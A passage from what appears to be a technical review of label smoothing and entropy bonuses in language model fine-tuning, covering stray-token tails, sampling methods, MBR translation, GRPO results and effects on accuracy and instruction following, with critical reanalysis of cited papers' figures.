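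Fine-tuning usually stops well before the model reaches the smoothed optimum, so the figure of ten stray tokens per hundred should not be taken as a prediction for a real model. Researchers could measure the risk by adding up the probability of all tokens outside, say, the 1,000 most likely at each position in ordinary responses. Multiple-choice entropy cannot be used to measure it, because rescaling the probabilities over the answer letters discards the probability of every other token.

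### Top-p, min-p and temperature

Most chat systems adjust plain sampling, and the usual adjustments easily remove a uniform tail. In the earlier example of training responses that are 60% "apple" and 40% "pear", the smoothed optimum gives the two words probabilities of 0.54 and 0.36 and leaves 0.10 for the tail. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.054, far above each tail token's probability of 7.8 × 10⁻⁷.

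| Decoder | "apple" | "pear" | Stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 54% | 36% | 10% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 57% | 38% | 5.3% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 62% | 37% | 0.4% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 64% | 36% | 0.04% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.00002% |

Top-p sampling excludes the tail only if p is no higher than about 1 − ε. "Apple" and "pear" have a combined probability of 0.90, so at p = 0.95 the sampler also keeps about 64,000 tail tokens to make up the remaining 0.05. A lower temperature removes nearly all of the tail at any of these settings, but it also favours "apple" over "pear" more strongly than the training data did.

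Min-p and top-p at 0.9 restore exactly the distribution there would have been without smoothing, reducing the entropy from 2.11 to 0.67 nats. At the optimum, a good decoder therefore removes all the entropy that smoothing added. A gain in diversity could survive decoding only if training stopped early and smoothing had left plausible alternatives such as "plum" with more probability than ordinary fine-tuning would.

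Smoothing also makes top-p sampling cut off fewer tokens. Because it multiplies the probabilities of plausible tokens by 1 − ε, a threshold of p acts like a threshold of p/(1 − ε) on the unsmoothed distribution. With ε = 0.1, for example, a threshold of 0.8 acts like 0.89. A comparison of smoothed and unsmoothed models at the same p could therefore show more varied responses from the smoothed model only because the sampler removed less. Min-p does not have this problem, since smoothing barely changes the ratios between the probabilities of plausible tokens.

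Hewitt and colleagues give a theoretical reason for cutting off the tail even in models trained without label smoothing. A language model incurs an infinite loss if it gives zero probability to a word that then appears, so it hedges by giving every word some probability. They describe the result as a mixture:

p(v) = λ × (true probability of v) + (1 − λ) × (nearly uniform probability of v).

This has the same form as the smoothed optimum, with λ in place of 1 − ε. In their account, truncation is an attempt to undo the smoothing by finding the words that the true distribution allows. They assume weaker smoothing in contexts with many good continuations, while label smoothing applies the same ε everywhere.

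By this standard, top-p often cuts too much. After the single word "Donald", GPT-2 large, an early language model, gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 removes every other continuation. Hewitt and colleagues instead propose eta sampling, which removes a word only if its probability is below

min(a, √a × e^(−H)),

where H is the entropy of the next-word distribution and a is a small constant such as 0.0009. The cut-off drops when many words are plausible. In the fruit example it is 0.0009, which keeps "pear" and removes the tail. People judged the long documents it produced more plausible than those from earlier truncation methods.

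*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) studies whether the entropy of a model's own text matches its loss on human text. It concludes that all current methods of correcting a mismatch, including truncation, reduce diversity, but it offers theoretical evidence that this trade-off is avoidable.

### Nonsense words from an entropy bonus

Li and colleagues show how a heavier tail can affect text sampled from a fine-tuned language model, although they tested an entropy bonus, also called a confidence penalty, rather than label smoothing. They trained on UltraFeedback with ordinary cross-entropy minus 0.1 times the entropy of the model's predictions, then sampled directly from the model. A passage about Atlantis was mostly fluent but contained fragments such as "éhoFLICT", "_calendar" and "ython". The passages from ordinary training and from GEM had no such fragments. When asked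 for a single-digit number, the model trained with the bonus also gave unrelated tokens more probability than the other models did.

The table gives one illustrative passage per model and contains an error. The printed prompt is about the largest star in the galaxy, but all three answers are about Atlantis. The clean passage from the paper's own method is labeled "GEM-LS". The "LS" stands for log-sigmoid, not label smoothing, and refers to a function that reweights the terms of the GEM loss.

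Li and colleagues attribute the nonsensical text to the gradient of the entropy with respect to each token's probability p, −(1 + ln p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. But training adjusts logits rather than probabilities, and Klypa and Cherednichenko find that the gradient with respect to the logits shrinks to zero for very unlikely tokens. The entropy bonus therefore does not push those tokens up strongly.

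It can still fill the tail, because the opposing push from cross-entropy shrinks as well. For a token that is not the observed one, the net push on the logit, with a bonus of weight γ, is

p × [γ(−ln p − H) − 1].

This is positive whenever p is below e^(−H − 1/γ). With γ = 0.1 and an entropy of 0.4 nats, training raises the probability of every token below about 0.00003. For label smoothing with ε = 0.1 and the Llama 3 vocabulary, the floor is 0.00000078, about 40 times lower. If training ran to the optimum on a single recorded answer, the entropy bonus would leave 23% of the probability in the tail, compared with 10% for label smoothing.

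Researchers commonly use these strengths or found them best, so the comparison is relevant in practice, but it applies only at the optimum. Earlier in training, the entropy bonus gives more support to plausible alternatives than label smoothing does. The Atlantis passage shows that a loss of this kind can put nonsense into sampled text within three passes over the data, but not how often label smoothing would do the same.

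An entropy bonus can also make diversity scores misleading. One such score is distinct-4, the number of different four-token sequences in the output divided by the total number of four-token sequences. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) trained four small language models from scratch with entropy bonuses of different weights.

| Weight of entropy bonus | Distinct-4 | Perplexity |
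|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.282 | 48.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.406 | 53.6 |
| 1 | 0.696 | 239.3 |
| 5 | 0.803 | 786.5 |

Mahapatra considers the largest weight the best overall setting. However, a perplexity of 787 means that the model predicted text about as well as an even guess among 787 tokens, and a random string of words would score close to 1 on distinct-4. Stray tokens could similarly improve a word-overlap score, so any test of label smoothing that used one would also need a measure of quality.

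### Repetition

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* drew attention to the opposite failure, in which a model repeats a phrase over and over. This happens mainly when the decoder searches for the most probable text. There is little evidence on how label smoothing affects such loops, but the form of the optimum suggests what to expect.

Greedy decoding would keep looping, because smoothing does not change how the tokens rank by probability. Under plain sampling, smoothing would shorten loops. If each token of a 20-token phrase has a probability of 0.999, the model repeats the whole phrase 98% of the time. If smoothing lowers each probability to 0.9, the model does so only 12% of the time. But the token that breaks the loop would nearly always be a very unlikely one, so the loop would usually end in a nonsensical word.

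Changing the sampler is a more direct remedy for repetition. When the repeated token has a probability above p, top-p removes every alternative and the loop cannot end. Hewitt and colleagues found that eta sampling broke out of repetition better than earlier methods. Smoothing could help top-p in a similar way by lowering the repeated token's probability below p, which would let some plausible alternatives back in. Mahapatra reports that the strongest entropy bonus reduced repetition by 78% compared with a moderate one, but perplexity was so high that the reduction is weak evidence about the quality of the text.

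### Sampling and minimum Bayes risk decoding in translation

Translation researchers have tested label smoothing with sampling directly, because one of their decoding methods depends on it. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding samples N translations of a sentence, compares each with all the others, and returns the one that resembles them most on average:

chosen translation = the h that maximizes (1/N) Σ u(h, r),

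where r runs over the sampled translations and u is a measure of similarity. Good but varied samples help this method, and samples full of errors ruin it.

*Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) argued for minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding because a model's most probable translation is often empty and is a poor summary of the whole distribution. For held-out sentences, 1,000 samples covered on average only 16% to 58% of the probability, depending on the language pair. The samples were mostly closer to human translations in length, word choice and word order than beam search output was. These models were trained without label smoothing, so the result shows that plain sampling can work reasonably well when the training target has no uniform tail.

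In *DC-MBR*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) then trained English–German models with different smoothing rates and scored the output with BLEURT, a neural network that rates a translation against a human one. The table gives results for MBR with 50 samples.

| ε | Beam search | MBR, temperature 1 | MBR, temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0 | 68.7 | 70.1 |
| 0.1 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 69.4 |
| 0.2 | 64.9 | 31.3 | 69.8 |
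| 0.3 | 64.6 | 21.0 | 69.8 |

Smoothing hardly affected beam search but severely degraded minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding at a temperature of 1. Drawing more samples did not solve the problem, since even with 250 per sentence, the smoothed model did much better at lower temperatures. Yan and colleagues used BLEURT both to choose translations and to score them, which favours MBR over beam search but cannot explain why MBR gets worse as the smoothing parameter ε rises.

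This result is the clearest evidence that the extra entropy did not come mainly from good alternative translations, which would have given MBR better candidates to choose from. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 recovered almost all of the loss, so the smoothed models could still produce good translations, but bad ones outnumbered them in the samples. At the lower temperature, the smoothed models scored slightly below the unsmoothed one, so smoothing gave sampling no lasting advantage in this test.

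Yan and colleagues also trained 45 models with the family of regularizers introduced by Meister and colleagues. The correlation between a model's token entropy and its MBR score was −0.99. In this experiment, models with higher entropy reliably produced worse samples, whichever regularizer in the family was used.

They prove that lowering the temperature can turn the optimum for one smoothing rate into the optimum for a smaller one. The idea is sound for a single recorded answer, but the printed formula leaves out the vocabulary size V. The correct temperature for moving from a rate ε₁ to a rate ε₂ is the ratio of the logit gaps:

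T = ln[(1 − ε₁)(V − 1)/ε₁] / ln[(1 − ε₂)(V − 1)/ε₂].

With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, reducing the effective label smoothing from 0.1 to 0.01 takes a sampling temperature of 0.85, while the printed formula gives 0.48. Lowering the temperature also stops being equivalent to reducing the smoothing when there are several good answers, because it changes their relative probabilities. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that it may harm open-ended writing, where diversity matters more.

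Their results for mBART-50, a pretrained multilingual translation model, already show a small drawback. With 50 samples, a temperature of 0.5 raised the average score over ten translation directions by 0.5 points but lowered the score in three of them.

Smoothing may help with top-p sampling. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports that turning smoothing off greatly improved candidates from plain sampling but worsened those from top-p. Smoothing makes top-p keep more tokens at a given p, and it may also improve the probabilities among the leading tokens. Either effect could explain part of the top-p result. Plain sampling without smoothing still did worse than top-p or beam search with it, so the choice of decoder mattered more than whether the model was trained with smoothing.

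## Reinforcement learning after smoothed fine-tuning

During reinforcement learning, a language model learns from its own samples, usually drawn at a temperature of 1. If label smoothing preserved useful alternatives, a smoothed model should find more correct solutions to learn from. Two groups tested this, and both found that smoothing made results worse. Aphale and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, tried to repair an overtrained model with smoothing, but their figures conflict with their explanation. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, applied smoothing from the start of fine-tuning and provide clearer evidence.

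### How GRPO learns from a group of samples

Both groups used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. GRPO then compares each reward with the average of these rewards. If two of eight solutions are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct solutions score 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below it. Training makes the correct solutions more likely and the others less likely.

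If all eight solutions are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the group provides no signal. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the expected variance of the rewards in a group of g samples is

p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g.

With p = 0.25 and g = 8, this is 0.25 × 0.75 × 7/8, or 0.16. The chance that a group provides no signal is (1 − p)^g + p^g, which is 10% in this example. Aphale and Liu calculate that more than half of groups of eight provide no signal once p falls below 0.083.

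The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using an average success rate can overstate the signal. If a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 0.5. Applying the formula to this average gives a variance of 0.22, even though no group provides any signal.

### Longer fine-tuning and worse results

Aphale and Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model for programming, on 5,000 problems with worked solutions. They stopped at five points between 1.0 and 5.8 passes over the data (epochs), then gave each version 400 steps of GRPO on about 1,100 other problems. Every 50 steps, they drew 20 solutions to each of 40 test problems. They also ran a larger evaluation, with 128 solutions per problem, before and after GRPO. The table gives averages over three training runs.

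| Epochs | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | Pass@1 before GRPO | Best pass@10 during GRPO | Pass@10 before GRPO, larger evaluation | Pass@10 after GRPO, larger evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 | 0.663 | 0.597 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 0.660 | 0.643 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 | 0.655 | 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 0.675 | 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 | 0.700 | 0.553 |

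The version with the highest pass@1 before GRPO had the lowest pass@10 during it. Developers often start reinforcement learning from the most accurate fine-tuned version, which would have been this one.

The larger evaluation shows a weaker effect. The gap between the 1.0-epoch and 5.8-epoch versions shrinks from 0.325 to 0.044, and GRPO lowered pass@10 for all five versions. The two evaluations are also hard to reconcile, because the 5.8-epoch version scored 0.553 in the larger one after GRPO, higher than its best average of 0.481 during training. Drawing more samples does not raise the estimate on average, so the evaluations probably differed in some other way.

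Aphale and Liu attribute the poor results to a cycle that starts with low entropy. In their account, an overtrained model writes nearly identical solutions, which receive the same reward, so learning stops. In one run, the 5.8-epoch version's pass@1 fell to 0.020 by step 200, and at that rate about 85% of groups would provide no signal. The lack of signal could explain why a failing run stays stuck, but not why it starts to fail, because the same version had a pass@1 of 0.187 before GRPO, at which only 19% of groups would provide no signal. By the variance formula, it started with a stronger signal than the 1.0-epoch version (0.133 against 0.112).

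The scores at step 200 also do not suggest that the model kept repeating the same solution. If it had, ten attempts at a problem would have succeeded about as often as one. Correct solutions had become rare, but pass@10 was 0.176, nearly nine times pass@1 and close to the 0.18 expected if every attempt at every problem had an independent 2% chance of success.

Longer fine-tuning did not have this effect on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs, its entropy fell from 0.399 to 0.185 nats and its pass@1 rose from 0.351 to 0.413. Its best pass@10 during GRPO stayed between 0.861 and 0.891, and the larger evaluation showed small gains at all four depths tested. Aphale and Liu point out that the model's pass@1 was always at least four times the 0.083 threshold. But the two models differ in size and original training, so the comparison does not show that staying above the threshold caused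 the difference.

Accuracy after fine-tuning was also a poor predictor of results after reinforcement learning in other experiments. *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) reports that GRPO worked best after 8 to 10 epochs of fine-tuning, while the model fine-tuned for 12 epochs started with the best score and barely improved. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found no significant correlation between accuracy before and after GRPO. The best amount of fine-tuning therefore seems to depend on the task.

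### Smoothing an overtrained model

Aphale and Liu then applied label smoothing with ε = 0.1 to the 5.8-epoch Qwen model to restore its entropy before GRPO. Separately, they added a penalty during GRPO on KL divergence from the starting model. The table gives results from one training run of each.

| Starting model | KL penalty | Pass@1 before GRPO | Best pass@10 during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 epochs | no | 0.137 | 0.824 |
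| 1.0 epochs | yes | 0.137 | 0.684 |
| 5.8 epochs | no | 0.187 | 0.527 |
| 5.8 epochs | yes | 0.187 | 0.461 |
| 5.8 epochs, smoothed | no | 0.600 | 0.214 |

The smoothed model had the highest pass@1 in the study before GRPO, but the lowest pass@10 during it. Aphale and Liu attribute the low pass@10 to the uniform tail, arguing that smoothing moved probability from the correct tokens to useless ones.

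This explanation predicts a lower pass@1, but pass@1 more than tripled. It was measured at a temperature of 1, so the decoder was not suppressing a heavy tail. The solutions averaged about 400 tokens. For 60% of solutions that long to contain no stray token, the tail could hold at most about 0.13% of the probability at each step, compared with 10% at the smoothed optimum. This limit is rough because a solution can contain a stray token in its reasoning and still be correct, but a pass@1 of 0.600 is hard to reconcile with much probability on useless tokens.

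The variance formula does not predict the failure either. At a pass@1 of 0.600, the expected variance is 0.21 and under 2% of groups would provide no signal. Both values are about the same as DeepSeek-Coder's, which trained without trouble.

Pass@10 cannot be lower than pass@1 for the same model on the same test. A peak of 0.214 therefore means either that the smoothed model lost most of its ability before the first check at step 50, or that the two figures come from different measurements. The second explanation is plausible because the two evaluations don't match. The 0.600 could also be an error, since it is closer to the other Qwen versions' pass@10 than to their pass@1, and the gains from uniform smoothing in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* were far smaller.

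Measured entropy could help settle the question, but Aphale and Liu give no figure and write only that the smoothed model had the highest entropy in the study. They also measured entropy only at the start of the response, which would not show how much probability the model gave to useless tokens in the rest of a solution.

The smoothing procedure is unclear too. The paper describes it as fine-tuning applied to the 5.8-epoch model, but does not specify the training data, learning rate or number of steps. The conference slides refer to label smoothing "during RL", which is probably loose wording, since GRPO has no target token to smooth. If the model received extra fine-tuning, the comparison also needs a model with the same extra training and no smoothing. Without one, the extra training alone could account for the change in pass@1.

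An earlier abstract stated that the smoothing and KL tests ruled out problems in the reinforcement learning stage as explanations for the failure. The later paper claims only that the failure is not a trivial result of the GRPO settings. Even that claim is based on one smoothing rate, one overtrained model and one random seed. The experiment also tests only whether smoothing can repair a model after its entropy has fallen, so it does not show whether smoothing from the start of fine-tuning would have prevented the fall.

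### Smoothing from the start of fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues ran that experiment on mathematical reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B for six epochs on 10,000 problems with long worked solutions, then trained them with GRPO on 10,000 different problems. They tried four smoothing rates. For comparison, they trained on targets that distributed the share ε according to the original model's predictions instead of evenly.

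In the "Name a fruit." example, with ε = 0.1, these model-based targets would give "pear" an extra 0.024 and "seven" only 0.0004. Uniform smoothing gives each 0.02.

The table gives average pass@1, in percent, over four mathematics tests and two programming tests after GRPO.

| ε | Qwen, uniform | Qwen, model-based | Llama, uniform | Llama, model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.06 | 55.06 | 34.12 | 34.12 |
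| 0.01 | 53.01 | 55.45 | 30.83 | 34.19 |
| 0.03 | 51.42 | 55.14 | 29.17 | 32.87 |
| 0.05 | 49.71 | 54.30 | 27.05 | 30.97 |
| 0.10 | 46.64 | 54.29 | 23.54 | 29.15 |

Uniform smoothing lowered accuracy at every rate, and higher rates lowered it more. The usual ε = 0.1 lowered Qwen's accuracy by 8.4 points and Llama's by 10.6. In the full set of results, the rows for ordinary training and ε = 0.01 exactly match the main results after GRPO, although the caption describes the full set as results from before reinforcement learning.

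Model-based targets did better than uniform smoothing at every rate, which is the most direct evidence that later training depends on which tokens receive the added probability. Part of the advantage may come from weaker softening, because model-based targets return some of ε to the observed token. On Qwen, model-based targets at ε = 0.1 still beat uniform smoothing at 0.01, but on Llama they did not. Giving the probability to tokens that were likely under the original model was less harmful than spreading it evenly, but at best it was only slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning.

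Zhao and colleagues do not report the smoothed models' accuracy, entropy or pass@k before GRPO, so smoothing could have damaged the models during fine-tuning, made GRPO less effective, or both. Stray tokens are a plausible cause, because GRPO sampled responses of up to 8,192 tokens at a temperature of 1. A 5,000-token response has an even chance of containing no stray token if the tail holds about 0.014% of the probability at each step. The optimum for ε = 0.01 puts about 70 times as much there.

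Their own method, GIFT, scored highest, at 59.55 for Qwen and 39.07 for Llama. It builds each target by adding a constant β to the original model's logit for the observed token, which leaves the ratios between the other tokens' probabilities unchanged. They attribute the gains to preserving these alternatives. But for Qwen they used β = 20, which multiplies the observed token's odds by about 485 million. The target then leaves more than 1% for other tokens only if the original model gave the observed token a probability below about one in five million. In nearly all contexts the target is practically the same as the ordinary one, so preserving alternatives is unlikely to explain Qwen's gain of 4.5 points. The explanation is more plausible for Llama, where β was 10 and the corresponding threshold is about 0.4%.

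### Adding entropy only where alternatives are plausible

Raising the temperature is another way to restore entropy in an overtrained model, and unlike uniform smoothing it favours the more likely alternatives. For example, if fine-tuning has left "apple", "pear" and "seven" with probabilities of 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001, a temperature of 2 raises "pear" to 0.09 but "seven" to only 0.009. *Internalize the Temperature* (2026) trains a low-entropy model to match a higher-temperature copy of itself. Temperatures of 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 all brought entropy back to the intended range. The same procedure made entropy rise without limit in a pretrained model that still had high entropy, so it suits only models whose entropy has already fallen.

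Fine-tuning can also encourage entropy selectively. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) adds a penalty that pulls the observed token's probability towards 0.5, but only where the model's two most likely tokens have a relatively low combined probability. Elsewhere, such as inside a fixed expression, it uses the ordinary loss. The paper compares this method with applying the same penalty at every position and with GEM, the diversity-preserving loss from Li and colleagues. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics tests after GRPO.

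| Fine-tuning loss | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 56.00 | 35.65 |
| GEM | 55.46 | 32.66 |
| Penalty at every position | 56.60 | 35.10 |
| Penalty at selected positions | 57.20 | 37.71 |

Both GEM and the selective penalty made Llama's responses more varied before GRPO, lowering Self-BLEU from 43.1 to 38.5 and 35.6 respectively. Only the selective penalty improved results after GRPO, so more varied responses were not enough on their own. The gain also depended on how many positions were selected. Llama scored 37.71 with the penalty at 30% of positions, but only 35.68 at 20% and 35.73 at 50%, almost the same as with ordinary training.

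A loss that narrows the model's output can improve accuracy before reinforcement learning but limit the gains from it. Chen and colleagues also tested DFT, which gives more weight to tokens the model already considers likely. With DFT, Llama's accuracy was 25.43 rather than 22.25 before GRPO, but 30.95 rather than 35.65 afterwards. *PriFT* (2026) also reports that DFT produced a stronger model before reinforcement learning, but that this model then gained less from it, especially on pass@16.

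Once reinforcement learning has begun, the reward can show which of the varied responses are correct. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a bonus only to correct solutions to which the original model assigned low probability. Despite its name, the method does not smooth labels. It improved both pass@1 and pass@k over standard GRPO. A general entropy bonus, which also rewards unusual wrong answers, helped on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with many valid solutions. It lowered performance on MATH500, a set of competition problems with fewer valid solutions.

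## Costs in accuracy, instruction following and memory

At the usual rate of ε = 0.1, label smoothing barely changes a fine-tuned model's accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Higher rates have sometimes lowered accuracy by several points. There is much less evidence on how well smoothed models follow instructions, and most of it comes from one small model whose scores fell as the smoothing rate rose. Smoothing can also use more GPU memory during training, because some memory-saving programs do not support it.

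### Accuracy after instruction tuning

The next table gives the accuracy figures, in percent, from the English experiments in which Huang and colleagues found lower calibration error.

| Instruction data | Model | MMLU, ordinary | MMLU, ε = 0.1 | ARC-Easy, ordinary | ARC-Easy, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Mistral 7B | 57.9 | 59.0 | 80.3 | 80.6 |
| Alpaca | Llama 3 8B | 63.8 | 63.6 | 86.3 | 86.4 |
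| Alpaca | Gemma 2 2B | 52.8 | 53.2 | 77.3 | 76.4 |
| Tulu3 | Mistral 7B | 60.0 | 60.3 | 84.3 | 84.0 |
| Tulu3 | Llama 3 8B | 65.1 | 64.6 | 85.7 | 85.8 |
| Tulu3 | Gemma 2 2B | 53.3 | 53.1 | 75.8 | 75.5 |
| OpenHermes | Mistral 7B | 60.2 | 60.2 | 86.7 | 85.7 |
| OpenHermes | Llama 3 8B | 65.4 | 64.6 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| OpenHermes | Gemma 2 2B | 54.1 | 54.2 | 81.6 | 81.3 |

Across the nine combinations, smoothing raised MMLU accuracy by an average of 0.02 percentage points and lowered ARC-Easy accuracy by an average of 0.26. On HellaSwag, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 0.6.

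Some of these differences are too small to mean anything. A test is a sample of possible questions, so a model with accuracy a on n questions has a standard error of

√(a(1 − a)/n).

MMLU has 14,042 test questions. At 65% accuracy, the standard error is 0.4 points and the 95% margin of error is about 0.8 points.

Both versions of a model answered the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. Only questions that exactly one version gets right affect the difference in accuracy. If these are a share d of the n test questions, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n). Huang and colleagues do not report d, but the formula gives the largest d at which each change would still exceed its 95% margin of error.

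| Comparison | Change (points) | Largest d |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Mistral 7B, Alpaca | +1.1 | 44% |
| MMLU, Llama 3 8B, OpenHermes | −0.8 | 23% |
| MMLU, Llama 3 8B, Tulu3 | −0.5 | 9% |
| ARC-Easy, Mistral 7B, OpenHermes | −1.0 | 6% |

Two versions of one model, fine-tuned on the same data, probably agree on most questions, so Mistral's gain and Llama's loss after fine-tuning on OpenHermes are likely to be real differences between the two versions of each model. The one-point drop on ARC-Easy is about 24 of 2,376 questions and could easily be chance. These margins don't include variation between training runs, which could change accuracy by a similar amount.

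### Other languages and higher smoothing rates

Huang and colleagues state in their multilingual study that smoothing lowered accuracy by at most 0.5 points. This holds for the averages over languages, where the largest loss at ε = 0.1 was 0.2 points, but accuracy fell more in some individual languages. In fine-tuning on OpenHermes, smoothing lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy from 49.0% to 47.4% in German and Llama 3.1 8B's from 45.9% to 44.6% in Arabic.

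Smoothing also produced two very large gains, both for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-ProX. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 35.0% when the model was fine-tuned on OpenHermes, and from 20.8% to 32.2% when it was fine-tuned on Alpaca. These gains are too large to be sampling error, but they probably do not reflect better knowledge either, because accuracy on GlobalMMLU changed by only 0.1 points in both cases.

The cause may be the method used to score this model's answers. Before any tuning, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 19.2% of the MMLU-ProX questions correctly but was confident in its choices, with an entropy of 0.39 bits, equivalent to an even choice among 1.3 options. If the scoring method favoured some options for reasons unrelated to the question, such as their length, smoothing could have weakened that bias.

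The appendix includes results for ε = 0.2. The table gives accuracy on the English questions of GlobalMMLU.

| Instruction data | Model | Ordinary targets | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Mistral 7B | 54.4 | 55.1 | 46.9 |
| Alpaca | Llama 3.1 8B | 61.1 | 61.4 | 61.2 |
| Alpaca | Gemma 2 2B | 51.1 | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Tulu3 | Mistral 7B | 57.8 | 57.4 | 56.6 |
| Tulu3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |
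| Tulu3 | Gemma 2 2B | 50.0 | 50.2 | 49.7 |
| OpenHermes | Mistral 7B | 59.0 | 58.4 | 58.2 |
| OpenHermes | Llama 3.1 8B | 62.7 | 62.4 | 62.7 |
| OpenHermes | Gemma 2 2B | 52.9 | 52.3 | 52.7 |

Mistral 7B fine-tuned on Alpaca scored 7.5 points lower at ε = 0.2 than with ordinary training, though it scored slightly higher at ε = 0.1. It also lost about five points in German and Spanish. These losses all come from the same fine-tuned model, so a single bad training run could have caused them. In the other eight combinations of model and dataset, the change at ε = 0.2 ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 0.1. The two larger models lost accuracy steadily on Tulu3 as ε rose.

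### Why multiple-choice accuracy is a weak proxy

MMLU only requires the model to choose an answer to a multiple-choice question. A user may instead ask for a whole response that satisfies several constraints, such as a list of three causes of a war, in lowercase, in under 50 words and as JSON (a standard text format for structured data).

IFEval measures instruction following with 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as including certain keywords, answering in JSON or replying in a given language (*Got Compute, but No Data*, 2025).

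Fine-tuning can improve instruction following while reducing knowledge. In *Ambient LLMs*, Daras, Papachristou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B without label smoothing on about 21,000 examples from a public instruction dataset. Its instruction-following score (IFEval) rose from 45.5 to 76.3, while its knowledge score (MMLU) fell from 75.6 to 72.9. Evaluating the model on MMLU alone would have made the training look harmful.

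*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that selecting better training examples improved results on knowledge tests but not on IFEval. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025), a study of simple, self-contained instructions, concludes that better task performance does not guarantee better instruction following. Stable MMLU scores after smoothing therefore do not rule out a loss in instruction following.

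### IFEval, coding and tool use

Daras and colleagues tested label smoothing as a baseline for their own method, fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B on the same instruction data at four smoothing rates. The table gives the model's scores on IFEval and on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems.

| ε | IFEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.8 | 68.0 |
| 0.05 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 64.2 |
| 0.2 | 55.1 | 64.3 |
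| 0.4 | 54.2 | 56.8 |

At ε = 0.1, the IFEval score was 1.1 points lower than with ordinary training, which is well within sampling error. If two models get different results on 20% of the 541 prompts, the 95% margin for the difference between their scores is 3.8 points. The 3.7-point drop at ε = 0.2 is just inside that margin, and the 4.6-point drop at 0.4 is just beyond it. The steady decline from 0.05 to 0.4 is better evidence that label smoothing lowers the score than any single comparison is.

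HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so the losses of about four points at 0.1 and 0.2 are also uncertain, but the loss of 11.2 points at 0.4 is too large to dismiss.

On the other tests, smoothing at ε = 0.2 raised mathematics and general reasoning scores by one to two points and lowered MMLU from 61.9 to 60.9. The average relative change over all eight tests was −0.3%. Smoothing did not recover the accuracy the model lost in fine-tuning, before which it had scored 65.6 on MMLU and 78.4 on HumanEval+.

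The closest test of structured output is the tool-use task in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, where the model had to write the tool's arguments in JSON. Most of the scores reported for this task are multiples of 1/97, so the test set probably has 97 examples. The best gain from smoothing, about three points, would then be three examples, too few to show either a benefit or a harm. The models also used greedy decoding, so any extra probability that smoothing gave to unlikely tokens would hardly have affected their output.

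No published study appears to compare large language models fine-tuned with and without label smoothing on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench, where a language model judges open-ended responses. Human ratings also seem to be missing, so the effect on helpfulness, tone and clarity is unknown.

### Instructions that smoothing might harm

If label smoothing does harm instruction following, the harm may be greatest in code, JSON and exact quotations, where a single wrong token can spoil the response, and smaller in essays, where one matters less. No experiment has tested this hypothesis directly.

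If smoothing left 0.1% of the probability in the tail at each step, a 500-token JSON object generated by plain sampling would have a 61% chance of containing no stray token. An essay would contain, on average, one odd word per thousand tokens, which many readers would overlook.

Label smoothing could also make a model exceed strict length limits. At the optimum for ε = 0.1, the model gives the end token a probability of only 0.9 even where the response must stop. Plain sampling would continue past that point one time in ten, for example by adding words to a one-word answer. Greedy decoding would avoid this problem, as would top-p sampling with a threshold below 0.9.

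Another possible explanation for the results from Daras and colleagues is that smoothing simply slows learning during fine-tuning. In their separate experiment without smoothing, going from two to six passes over a larger dataset raised IFEval from 71.0 to 80.8 but lowered MMLU and HumanEval+. A model that had learned less should therefore have scored higher on those last two tests, but the smoothed model at ε = 0.2 scored lower on both.

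Researchers could separate these explanations by scoring each type of IFEval instruction under both greedy decoding and plain sampling. If stray tokens are the cause, the losses should appear mainly under plain sampling and mainly on strict formats.

### Memory during training

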